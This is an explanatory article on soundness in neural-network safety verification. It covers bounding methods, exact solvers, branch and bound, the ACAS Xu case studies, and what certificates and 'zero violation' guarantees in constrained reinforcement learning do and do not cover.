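# Soundness and zero-violation guarantees in neural-network safety verification, and why sampling cannot supply them

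## What does it mean for a verifier to be sound?

Neural-network verification tries to prove that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. Engineers more often test a network by running it on many examples and counting the failures. Testing is easy and finds many faults, but its results cover only the examples they ran. A proof also covers the inputs nobody will ever try, but it has value only if the verifier, the program that produced it, is *sound*, meaning that it never certifies a false claim.

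### Networks, specifications and verdicts

A trained neural network is a fixed function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers such as pixel values or sensor readings, θ is the list of trained parameters, and the output is another list of numbers. In a classifier, each output number is the score of one class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Anyone who has the parameters can compute f at any single x, but there are too many possible inputs to compute it at all of them.

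A *specification* is a precise statement of the inputs considered and of what the network must do on them. The usual form is

for every x in region C, h(x) is above 0,

where h is a safety score computed from the network's output. Take a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "stop sign". Let C contain every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than a small amount ε, and let h(x) be the score of "stop sign" minus the highest score of any other class. If h stays above 0 throughout C, no disturbance of that size can change the label. Researchers call this property local robustness. Any x in C at which h(x) is 0 or less is a *violation*, or counterexample. (Szász and colleagues let ties pass and ask only that the score not fall below 0.)

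Specifications can also describe how a system should behave. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and neural networks can replace its large lookup tables of advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts that Reluplex, the first solver of its kind built for deep networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks.

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns the verdict "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A "holds" verdict and its specification together form a *certificate*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the field's annual competition, which uses other names for the verdicts. In the competition, the specification file describes the counterexamples, not the desired behaviour. For the stop sign, it would describe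 an image within ε of the photograph on which some other class wins. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the tool has proved no such image exists, so the property holds. "Sat" means that the tool has found a violation.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if the property is true whenever the verdict is "holds". It is *complete* if the verdict is "holds" whenever the property is true, given enough time. The two definitions exclude different combinations of verdict and truth:

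| Verdict | The property is true on the whole region | The region contains a violation |
|---|---|---|
| "holds" | correct | false certificate; soundness excludes it |
| "violated" | false alarm; completeness excludes it | correct |
| "unknown" | missed proof; completeness excludes it | no answer; neither definition excludes it |

Soundness requires only that a verifier never issue a false certificate. A verifier that returns "unknown" for every question is therefore sound, even though it is useless.

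An *attack* is a search for a violating input, often guided by the network's gradients. Suppose a program runs an attack and returns "holds" if it finds no violation. Szász and colleagues point out that this program is complete, because whenever there is no violation, the search finds none and the program correctly returns "holds". It is also unsound, because the search can miss a violation that exists.

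A network with two neurons is enough to show it. Let the input x be a single number between 0 and 1, and let

h(x) = max(0, x − 0.705) + max(0, 0.705 − x) − 0.0005.

The two max terms are neurons of the most common type, and together they give the distance between x and 0.705. The score is therefore above 0 everywhere except within 0.0005 of that point. Tests at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 all pass, and even the two nearest points, 0.70 and 0.71, score 0.0045. But the statement "for every x between 0 and 1, h(x) is above 0" is false, so a sound verifier may answer "violated" or "unknown" but must not answer "holds".

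The competition's scoring gives a rough idea of how its organisers weigh these outcomes. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must prove it, because it can supply the violating input for the organisers to run through the network, whereas no single input can confirm a "holds" verdict.

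It is hard to build a verifier that is both sound and complete. For ordinary software, Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that by Rice's theorem no tool can decide, for every program, whether the program is correct. A tool must therefore give up full automation, generality, or completeness, but not soundness, which they call a requirement of all formal methods. For the usual kinds of neural network, the obstacle is computation time. The verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of verifiers on air-to-air collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, accordingly makes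 completeness conditional on having enough resources to run the algorithm to its end. With a time limit, even a complete verifier can return "unknown", which is not evidence of danger, because the network may be safe but the proof may take too long to complete.

### Words that change places

Authors use these terms differently, which can reverse the meaning of a claim. *Soundness and Completeness*, an online guide to neural-network verification, calls a method complete if it always ends in a yes or a no. A verifier that proves every true property but returns "unknown" for every false one is incomplete under that definition but complete under the definition of Szász and colleagues.

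Some papers go further and swap "sound" and "complete" outright. *on definition of soundness and completeness*, a post to a discussion group on compilers, records its writer's puzzlement at this. Lecture slides by Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, give an argument that makes the swap understandable. A verifier is sound if P is true whenever the tool claims P. Equivalently, the tool never claims P when P is false. If every refusal to certify counts as an alarm, a sound verifier raises an alarm for every faulty program, which makes it complete as a bug finder.

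The term "false positive" is ambiguous because sources disagree about which result is positive. Teaching slides from the University of Washington count an alarm as positive, so a missed violation is a false negative. The guide *Soundness and Completeness* counts "safe" as positive, so it calls the same error a false positive and states that sound methods never produce one. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, remarks that once people bring in such terms, there is no hope of a clear conclusion. "False accept" avoids the ambiguity because it names what the tool did.

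### Gates and their error rates

A *gate* is any rule that accepts or rejects an input, an output or a proposed change to a system. Meyer's everyday example is the bank that screens card payments. Customers grumble that it accepts too much, and when it blocks their own card in some faraway place they grumble that it rejects too much. Two numbers describe how well a gate does:

- the *false-accept rate*, δ = P(accept | the case is unsafe);
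- the *true-accept rate*, TPR = P(accept | the case is safe).

The vertical bar means "given that", so δ is the share of unsafe cases the gate lets through, and TPR is the share of safe cases it lets through. A good gate has a low δ and a high TPR. Both rates are defined only for a given gate and probability distribution over cases.

Suppose a gate stops every unsafe case except those of one odd type, which makes up one in a thousand of the unsafe cases that normally arrive. Then δ, the fraction of unsafe cases the gate lets through, is 0.001. If an adversary learns of the weakness and submits only cases of that type, δ rises to 1 even though the gate is the same, because δ depends on the distribution of cases as well as on the gate.

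A verifier becomes a gate when someone adopts the rule "accept if the verdict is 'holds'". For example, an engineering team might install a new version of a network only on that condition. Each case is a whole network with its specification, and it is unsafe if the region contains any violation. If the verifier is sound, the gate accepts no unsafe case, so δ is 0 under every distribution, including one that an adversary picks. If the verifier is complete and has enough time, TPR is 1 under every distribution. A useless verifier that always returns "unknown" has δ = 0 and TPR = 0, while a gate that accepts everything has δ = 1 and TPR = 1.

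However, δ = 0 does not imply soundness, because soundness must hold for every case, including those with probability zero. A gate can have δ = 0 under some distribution and still accept unsafe cases if they have probability zero under it. For example, a uniform draw from an interval has probability zero of hitting a single unsafe point, but anyone who knows the point can enter it as an input.

### Where the requirement came from

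The term "sound" comes from mathematical logic. A system of proof rules is sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Researchers in program verification adopted both terms and apply them to analysis tools instead of proof rules.

Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could tell in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical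 cases.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online essay, observes that trying every input proves a function correct if it has finitely many inputs. Dijkstra's remark is therefore too strong if read literally. Present-day computers could test every input to his multiplier, but not to an image classifier. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, of the sort researchers use to try out verifiers, has 784 pixels. If each pixel may stay as it is or move one shade up or down, there are 3^784 pictures to try, a number with 375 digits. Dijkstra's remedy carries over to neural networks much better than his remark does. He argued that sampling is all anyone can do while the mechanism is a black box, so a proof has to use the mechanism's internal structure. For a neural network, that means the parameters θ and the way the layers fit together.

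In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of how to do this for programs, called abstract interpretation. When a program's behaviour is too complicated to work out exactly, the analysis replaces the set of possible behaviours with a larger, simpler set that contains it. Any property that holds for everything in the larger set also holds for the real program. Urban and Miné describe this as erring on the safe side. The analysis can raise a false alarm when the larger set contains a bad behaviour that the program can never show. Many neural-network verifiers compute their bounds on the same principle.

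Other tool builders decided that soundness was too demanding. ESC/Java, which a Compaq research laboratory began in 1997, looked for likely run-time errors in Java programs and was by design neither sound nor complete. Its designers wanted few and useful warnings, so they let the tool miss some errors, including errors from integer overflow and from several threads running at once. This trade-off is sensible for a programmer who wants to find bugs quickly, but not for anyone who means to rely on a clean report as proof. It is also common, and in Smaragdakis's judgement no practical analysis of whole programs is sound.

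Aviation took the stricter view. Software on commercial aircraft has to satisfy the DO-178C standard, and in December 2011 the standards body RTCA published a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets proof replace some of the testing. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, described the draft in 2010. Under the draft, an analysis counted as formal only if its method was sound, meaning that it never reported a property as true when the property might be false. Applicants had to justify the soundness of each method they used. Part of the reason, Brown and colleagues noted, was that some requirements contain "always" or "never", and a finite set of test cases cannot in general verify them. They did not expect proof to replace all testing, and tests of the final executable code remained mandatory.

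Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that Airbus replaced some tests with proofs for critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. They also explain that the supplement rules out formal analysis for finding code that corresponds to no requirement. Any practical tool would miss some of that code, which makes the tool unsound for this purpose, so engineers have to look for it by review.

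Soundness in this sense is always relative to a description of the system. Urban and Miné note that a tool may be sound only for part of a programming language, or only for arithmetic on exact real numbers, and that its documentation must then state the limitation. The aviation draft likewise asked applicants to describe and justify every assumption behind an analysis, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. If the sensor delivers a value outside that range, the proof no longer applies.

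## How can a program rule out violations over infinitely many inputs?

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because it calculates with sets of numbers instead of single numbers. Like abstract interpretation of ordinary programs, it relies on *over-approximation*. It starts from the input region and computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every output the network can produce from that region, and possibly others. If this set contains no unsafe output, the verifier can answer "holds". Otherwise the answer is "unknown" until the verifier does more work.

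A network with two neurons is enough to show the main methods. Its input x can be any number from −1 to 1, and it computes

h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, −x), y = 1.5 − h1 − h2.

The function max(0, z), called the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Let y be the safety score. The property to prove is that y is above 0 for every x from −1 to 1. A person can see that this is true because h1 + h2 is the distance between x and 0, which is at most 1, so y never falls below 0.5. A program has to prove it using rules that would work just as well on thousands of neurons.

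### Intervals

The simplest over-approximation is interval propagation, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. It needs two rules:

- For a weighted sum, the lower limit combines each positive weight with the lower limit of its input and each negative weight with the upper limit. The upper limit does the reverse.
- For a ReLU, an input between a and b gives an output between max(0, a) and max(0, b), because the ReLU never falls as its input rises.

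In the small network, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5 − 0 − 0 = 1.5. This interval includes unsafe values, so the verdict is "unknown".

The true range of y is 0.5 to 1.5. The interval is too wide because h1 reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h2 reaches 1 only at x = −1. No input makes both equal 1, but separate intervals for h1 and h2 can't represent that.

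One remedy is to cut the region into pieces. For x between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, so h2 is 0 and y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half gives the same limits by symmetry. The halves cover the whole region, so the property holds. The position of the cut matters. If the verifier cuts at x = 0.5 instead, the left-hand piece has h1 up to 0.5 and h2 up to 1, which puts the lower limit of y at exactly 0. The property requires y to be above 0, so the verifier has to cut again.

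### Why the result is sound

The proof that over-approximation is sound is short. Let f_k be the function that layer k computes. Let S_0 be a set that contains the region, and let S_k be the set that the verifier computes from S_(k−1). The rule for each layer has to meet one requirement:

if v is in S_(k−1), then f_k(v) is in S_k.

Any input x in the region lies in S_0. By the requirement for layer 1, f_1(x) lies in S_1. By the requirement for layer 2, f_2(f_1(x)) lies in S_2, and so on to the last layer, so the network's output at x lies in the final set. This holds for every x in the region, so if the final set contains no unsafe output, no input in the region causes a violation.

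A finite calculation can cover an infinite region because the number of steps depends on the number of layers, not the number of inputs. A verifier can also be checked one layer type at a time, since each type needs only its own small proof. But a single faulty rule invalidates the guarantee. For example, a programmer who forgot to switch limits for negative weights would compute a "lower limit" of 1.5 for y and could certify false claims.

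The property can be true even when the final set contains unsafe values, as in the small network. Interval propagation on its own is sound but incomplete. It takes little more computation than running the network twice.

### Straight lines in place of the bend

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Weighted sums preserve such relationships exactly, and only the bend in the ReLU spoils them. The remedy is to trap the bend between straight lines. If z lies between a and b, with a below 0 and b above it, then

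max(0, z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a).

The right-hand side is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the graph never rises above it. For both neurons in the small network a is −1 and b is 1, which gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. Since y subtracts both neurons, upper limits on them give a lower limit on y:

y ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The x terms cancel, and the result is the true minimum without any cut. The cancellation reflects that one neuron can be large only where the other is small, which intervals don't capture.

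CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) apply this idea to deep networks. They work backwards from the output, replacing neurons with lines until only the inputs are left. To get a lower bound on the output, they replace a neuron that has a positive coefficient with a line below its graph, and one that has a negative coefficient with a line above it. It is easy to calculate the minimum of the resulting formula over a box of inputs.

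The line below the graph can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, because all such lines stay on or under the ReLU. DeepPoly uses α = 0 or α = 1, depending on which side of zero the neuron's range mostly lies. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final limit. Every slope it may choose is valid, so a poor choice makes the limit looser but not unsound.

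Linear relaxation is still incomplete, and it does not always beat simpler methods. In the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) works through a toy collision-avoidance network with two output scores, where the verifier must show that the first score always exceeds the second. DeepPoly bounds the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between −1.25 and about 1.08. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. Interval propagation that also tracks formulas gives ranges of 1 to 7 and −1.25 to 0.75, so the proof succeeds. DeepPoly fails here because its linear lower bounds let two ReLU outputs fall to −1, although no ReLU output can be negative. A verifier can also run both methods and intersect the sets they compute, because the true outputs lie in both. In Urban's example, this narrows the ranges to 1 to 4.5 and −1.25 to about 0.42.

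### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Another incomplete method summarises the whole network in one number. A *Lipschitz constant* L is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. It is valid for the safety score h on a region if

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs in the region. Suppose someone runs the network at a point x0 and finds a *margin* m = h(x0) above 0. At any other input the score is at least m − L × distance(x, x0), which stays above 0 as long as the distance is less than m/L. A margin of 0.5 and a constant of 10 therefore certify every input closer to x0 than 0.05. At a distance of exactly 0.05 the guarantee runs out, since the score could have fallen to 0.

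The constant has to come from the network's weights. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, and the weights of a layer of weighted sums limit how much it can magnify a change. Multiplying the layers' maximum magnification factors gives a valid L for the whole network. In the small network, with changes measured by the largest change in any single number, the first layer has a factor of 1 and the final sum has a factor of 2, so L = 2. The best possible constant is 1, because y changes exactly as fast as x does. With the margin of 1.5 at x = 0, the best constant would certify the whole region, but L = 2 certifies only the inputs within 0.75 of that point. Overestimates multiply across layers, so if the factor for each of ten layers were twice as large as it needed to be, the certified radius would be 1,024 times too small.

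Several points can certify a region that is too large for one. At x = 0.8 and x = −0.8 the small network has a margin of 0.7, which certifies every input within 0.35 of each point. Together with x = 0, these points cover the whole region, so three runs of the network and a valid L are enough to prove a claim about infinitely many inputs. However, an engineer cannot safely estimate L from the samples, because the network's output may change faster between untested points than between tested ones.

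The method works correctly on the score max(0, x − 0.705) + max(0, 0.705 − x) − 0.0005, which passed every test at intervals of 0.01 despite having violations between two of them. The score's smallest Lipschitz constant is 1, and the tests at 0.70 and 0.71 each have a margin of 0.0045, so each test certifies every input less than 0.0045 away. The uncertified inputs between the two tests run from 0.7045 to 0.7055 inclusive, and these are exactly the violations.

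Covering a region this way soon takes too much computation as the number of inputs grows. If each point certifies 0.05 in every direction, about ten points cover a line of length 1. A region with five inputs needs about 100,000 points, and one with 784 inputs, such as the pixels of an image, needs about 10^784. Lipschitz certificates are therefore most useful for small neighbourhoods of individual points.

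### Exact methods

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Once each neuron is known to be active or inactive, the bends disappear and the output is a linear function of the input. The small network has four combinations to check:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this combination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | 1.5 − x, at least 0.5 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | 1.5 + x, at least 0.5 |
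| active | active | only 0 | 1.5 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 1.5 |

(At x = 0 a neuron counts as either, since both formulas give 0.) No combination allows a score of 0 or less, so the property holds. This procedure is sound and complete, but n neurons can have up to 2^n combinations, so practical exact methods try to avoid listing them all.

Solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) look for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. The verifier gives the solver the network's equations, the limits of the region and the opposite of the desired property, here y ≤ 0. Any solution is a violation, so the answer "unsat", meaning that no solution exists, proves the property.

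The best-known solver built for this purpose is Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear conditions, by allowing the ReLU conditions to be temporarily false during the search. The paper's running example uses the same two neurons and asks for an x between 0 and 1 at which h1 + h2 lies between 0.5 and 1. The search starts with every value at 0, so the sum is too small. It raises the sum to 0.5, and then h1 to 0.5 to match. Now h1 no longer equals max(0, x), because x is still 0, so the search raises x to 0.5. This makes h2 = max(0, −0.5) = 0. Every condition now holds, so the search ends without considering the active and inactive cases separately. Reluplex splits the problem into those two cases only when repairs to a neuron keep failing, and the paper's experiments set the threshold at five repairs.

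*Mixed-integer programming* gives the same problem to an optimiser. For a neuron h = max(0, z) whose input lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, the program adds a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, together with the conditions

0 ≤ h ≤ uδ and z ≤ h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the second condition forces h to equal z, and with δ = 0, the first forces h to equal 0. The optimiser then minimises the safety score. For the small network, the minimum is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, which proves the property because it is above 0. Allowing fractional values of δ reduces the conditions to the straight-line limits of linear relaxation, which makes the problem easier to solve but the answer less exact.

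Some tools compute the exact set of outputs instead. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, NNV, which can carry either exact or over-approximated sets through a network layer by layer. When a property fails, NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of violating inputs. Reluplex, mixed-integer programming and exact set computation are complete for ReLU networks with linear specifications, given enough time and exact arithmetic.

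### Why exactness is expensive

Verification can take an enormous amount of time because the problem is NP-complete. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a short piece of evidence is enough to check a "yes" answer quickly. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether a region contains a violation is a problem in NP because a violating input is evidence for "yes", and running the network once on that input checks it.

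To show that the question is as hard as any in NP, Katz and colleagues translated a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into neural networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. For this clause, add up t = a + b + (1 − c). One ReLU then computes

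1 − max(0, 1 − t),

which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. Adding these values over all n clauses gives n exactly when the whole formula is true.

The network must also reject inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) identifies them. For x between 0 and 1, it equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The construction printed in the Reluplex paper fails to exclude 0.5, but substituting this expression repairs the proof. An input counts as a violation if the clause total is n and the expression is 0 for every variable. The network then has a violation exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was always fast and exact could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

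NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. The networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs, which allow 2^300 combinations of active and inactive states. But once Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, tighter limits often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

Running time still rises steeply with the size of the region. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex proved local robustness within a distance of 0.01 in 6 seconds, within 0.05 in 1,331 seconds and within 0.1 in 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. In a larger region, more neurons could be either active or inactive.

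How hard a network is to verify depends on its form as well as its behaviour. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It replaces neurons whose state is certain with neurons whose state is uncertain. They also report that the verifier α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per question, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be robust. For one of the classifiers, it failed to finish 14% of the questions.

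### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers combine fast approximate limits with exact case-splitting, in a scheme called *branch and bound*:

1. Compute a lower limit on the safety score over the region, usually by linear relaxation. If it is above 0, this part of the region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search for a violation. If the search finds one, answer "violated".
3. Otherwise, split the part in two and return to step 1 for each half. A split can divide the range of an input, or it can put the cases where some neuron is active in one half and those where it is inactive in the other.

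When every part is finished, the verifier answers "holds". This answer is sound because the parts together cover the region and each lower limit is sound. The method is also complete for ReLU networks if the verifier splits on neurons and uses exact linear optimisation at the end. After at most n splits along any branch, no undecided neuron is left, so the network is linear on that part and the optimiser can find its exact minimum. If the verifier stops early, it answers "unknown", and the method is then sound but incomplete.

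The better kind of split depends on the problem. Splitting inputs is practical when a network has only a few, but an image has thousands. PyRAT, another of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

Fast linear methods have difficulty with splits on neurons. Suppose one part contains only the network inputs for which a neuron's input z is 0 or less. In a deep network, z depends on many network inputs at once, so this part is not a simple box, and a method that minimises over the whole original box ignores the condition z ≤ 0. Earlier tools passed each part to a linear-programming solver, which is slow.

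*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) showed how to include the condition in the fast calculation, using adjustable parameters β. Wherever z ≤ 0, adding βz with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the score, so any lower limit on the sum is also a lower limit on the score within that part. For example, let x range from −1 to 1, let the part contain only x ≤ 0 (so z = x), and let the score be 0.5 − x. Minimising the score over the whole range gives −0.5, at x = 1, which is outside the part. With β = 1, the sum is 0.5 − x + x = 0.5 everywhere, which proves that the score is at least 0.5 on the part. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound limit, so the verifier adjusts β to get the highest limit it can.

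The calculation runs in parallel on graphics processors, which let Wang and colleagues make branch and bound up to 1,000 times faster than versions built on linear programming. Their method became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2021, 2025 and 2026.

### The aircraft networks, then and now

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has been the standard test case since Reluplex. Its original lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a problem for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental replacement used 45 small networks that together took less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) and its speed, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

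Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient as proof. On eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each, the best of five existing general-purpose solvers answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

The team then checked ten safety properties, some on many networks and some on one. Although *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* credits Reluplex with proving all ten, the original results were more mixed:

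| Property | What it requires | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | proved on 41 networks; no answer in time on 4 |
| 2 | Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | proved on 1 network; violated on 35 |
| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | each proved on 42 networks |
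| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent within a particular region | each proved on 1 network |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | no answer in time |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated |

The proofs of property 1 took 394,517 seconds in total, more than four and a half days. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the specification had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's proofs were not strictly sound, because it used rounded arithmetic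 for speed.

By 2026 the same problem was nearly routine. Ladner and colleagues ran a competition that checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved every case. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds on most cases. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors.

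Results from another entry, SuperSimple, show how much verification depends on branch and bound. SuperSimple tries once to find a violation and once to prove the property by linear relaxation, and never splits. It found 38 of the 47 violations but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

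## What does a certificate of zero violations cover, and what does it leave out?

A sound verifier's "holds" verdict rules out every violation within its specification, but no others. To judge what a certificate means for a real system, a reader needs to know the property, the input region, the network, and the assumptions about the environment, meaning everything that produces the network's inputs or acts on its outputs.

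The small network from the previous section computes y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and y is above 0 for every x from −1 to 1. This certificate is correct, but the system can still fail in four ways:

| Part | What the certificate assumes | A failure outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | y has to be above 0 | If safety really requires y to be above 0.6, the network fails at x = 1, where y = 0.5 |
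| Region | x lies between −1 and 1 | At x = 2, y = −0.5 |
| Network | the weights are those in the formula | If retraining changes 1.5 to 0.9, then y = −0.1 at x = 1 |
| Environment | x is the true value | A sensor that cannot report more than 1 turns a true value of 2 into 1, so the network computes 0.5 instead of −0.5 |

Certificates for realistic systems have the same gaps. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, studied networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They proved some of the networks' advice safe for intruders in level flight, but found collisions when the intruder was climbing or descending, which the proof did not cover. The proof also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", so it did not cover a wrong all-clear. In another of their examples, a car follows a second car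 that drives at constant speed, so the proof no longer applies if the car in front brakes. Rounding on real hardware can also make the deployed network a slightly different function from the mathematical one in the proof.

### Four meanings of "zero violations"

People use the phrase for at least four claims:

- None observed: n trials produced no violation.
- None expected, or none with high probability: an average stays within a limit, or the chance of a violation is small.
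- Probability zero: a random case from a stated distribution has probability 0 of being a violation.
- None anywhere: the region contains no violation.

A sound verifier certifies that the region contains no violations. It follows that, for cases within the region, violations have probability zero under any distribution, no average exceeds the limit, and no trial fails. Probability zero is a weaker claim than the absence of violations, but it still keeps the average within the limit and means that any number of random trials will almost surely be clean. None of these implications holds in reverse.

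Consider again the network whose score is the distance between x and 0.705, minus 0.0005. Its violations fill one thousandth of the interval from 0 to 1. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so more than a third of such test runs would observe zero violations. (A clean record does support an upper bound on the violation rate, at a stated confidence.)

Probability zero does not imply "none anywhere" either, since a uniform draw has no chance of hitting a single unsafe point. A ReLU network's score is continuous, so if it is below 0 at one point, it is also below 0 at nearby points. If the distribution gives every small neighbourhood in the region positive probability, those points together have positive probability, so a violation can have probability zero only where the score is exactly 0. But the inputs a system meets in normal use may never come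 from large parts of the region, and even a large violation there has probability zero.

Claims about expected values are common in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error while keeping some cost within a limit. The usual model is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the program moves between states by choosing actions. Each action brings a loss, which the program tries to minimise, and one or more costs, such as fuel use, which have limits. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

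Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove a typical theorem about an algorithm called S-OPS. It learns over T episodes of L steps each, with |X| states, |A| actions and m costs, and each cost lies between 0 and 1 per step. The limit on the total of cost i in an episode is α_i. The learner starts with a policy whose expected total for cost i is at most a known number β_i, which is below α_i. The smallest of the gaps α_i − β_i is d. The theorem states that for any p between 0 and 1, if the algorithm's learning rate and exploration parameter both equal

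√( L ln(8m|X|²|A|T/p) / (T|X||A|) ),

then, with probability at least 1 − p, both of the following hold:

- in every episode, the expected total of each cost i is at most α_i;
- the regret is at most Õ( L²|X|√(|A|T)/d + L|X|³|A|/d ).

The regret is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best fixed policy that respects the limits, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. (The paper writes δ for p.)

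The theorem is weaker than a guarantee of no violations anywhere in two ways. First, with probability up to p, some episode may break the limit. Second, the limit applies to expected cost, an average over all the ways an episode could go, so a single episode's actual cost can exceed it.

S-OPS uses this second freedom. Before each episode it computes a cautious upper estimate w of a candidate policy's expected cost. With a single cost, if w is above the limit α, it runs the known safe policy with probability (w − α)/(w − β) and the candidate otherwise. Suppose α = 10, β = 6 and w = 14. Each policy then runs with probability one half, and the expected cost is at most 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 14 = 10. That counts as no violation, although half of such episodes run a policy whose own expected cost may be as high as 14.

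Other papers use "zero violation" for different quantities. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves zero violation for an expected total over an episode, and contrasts this with a limit on every step. Its example is a drone that may briefly use a lot of energy but must not drain its battery. A limit on total energy use suits the drone better than a limit on each step, but a limit on the expected total still allows some flights to drain the battery. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses a discounted expectation, in which later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of the same cost at the start.

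Some guarantees let an episode below the limit offset an episode above it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes this measure from a sum that counts only the violations. With offsetting, exceeding the limit by 5 and then staying 5 below it adds up to zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, report that all earlier regret bounds for primal-dual methods, a leading family of algorithms, allowed such offsetting. They object that this makes the learning process unsafe, because the guarantee covers only the final policy.

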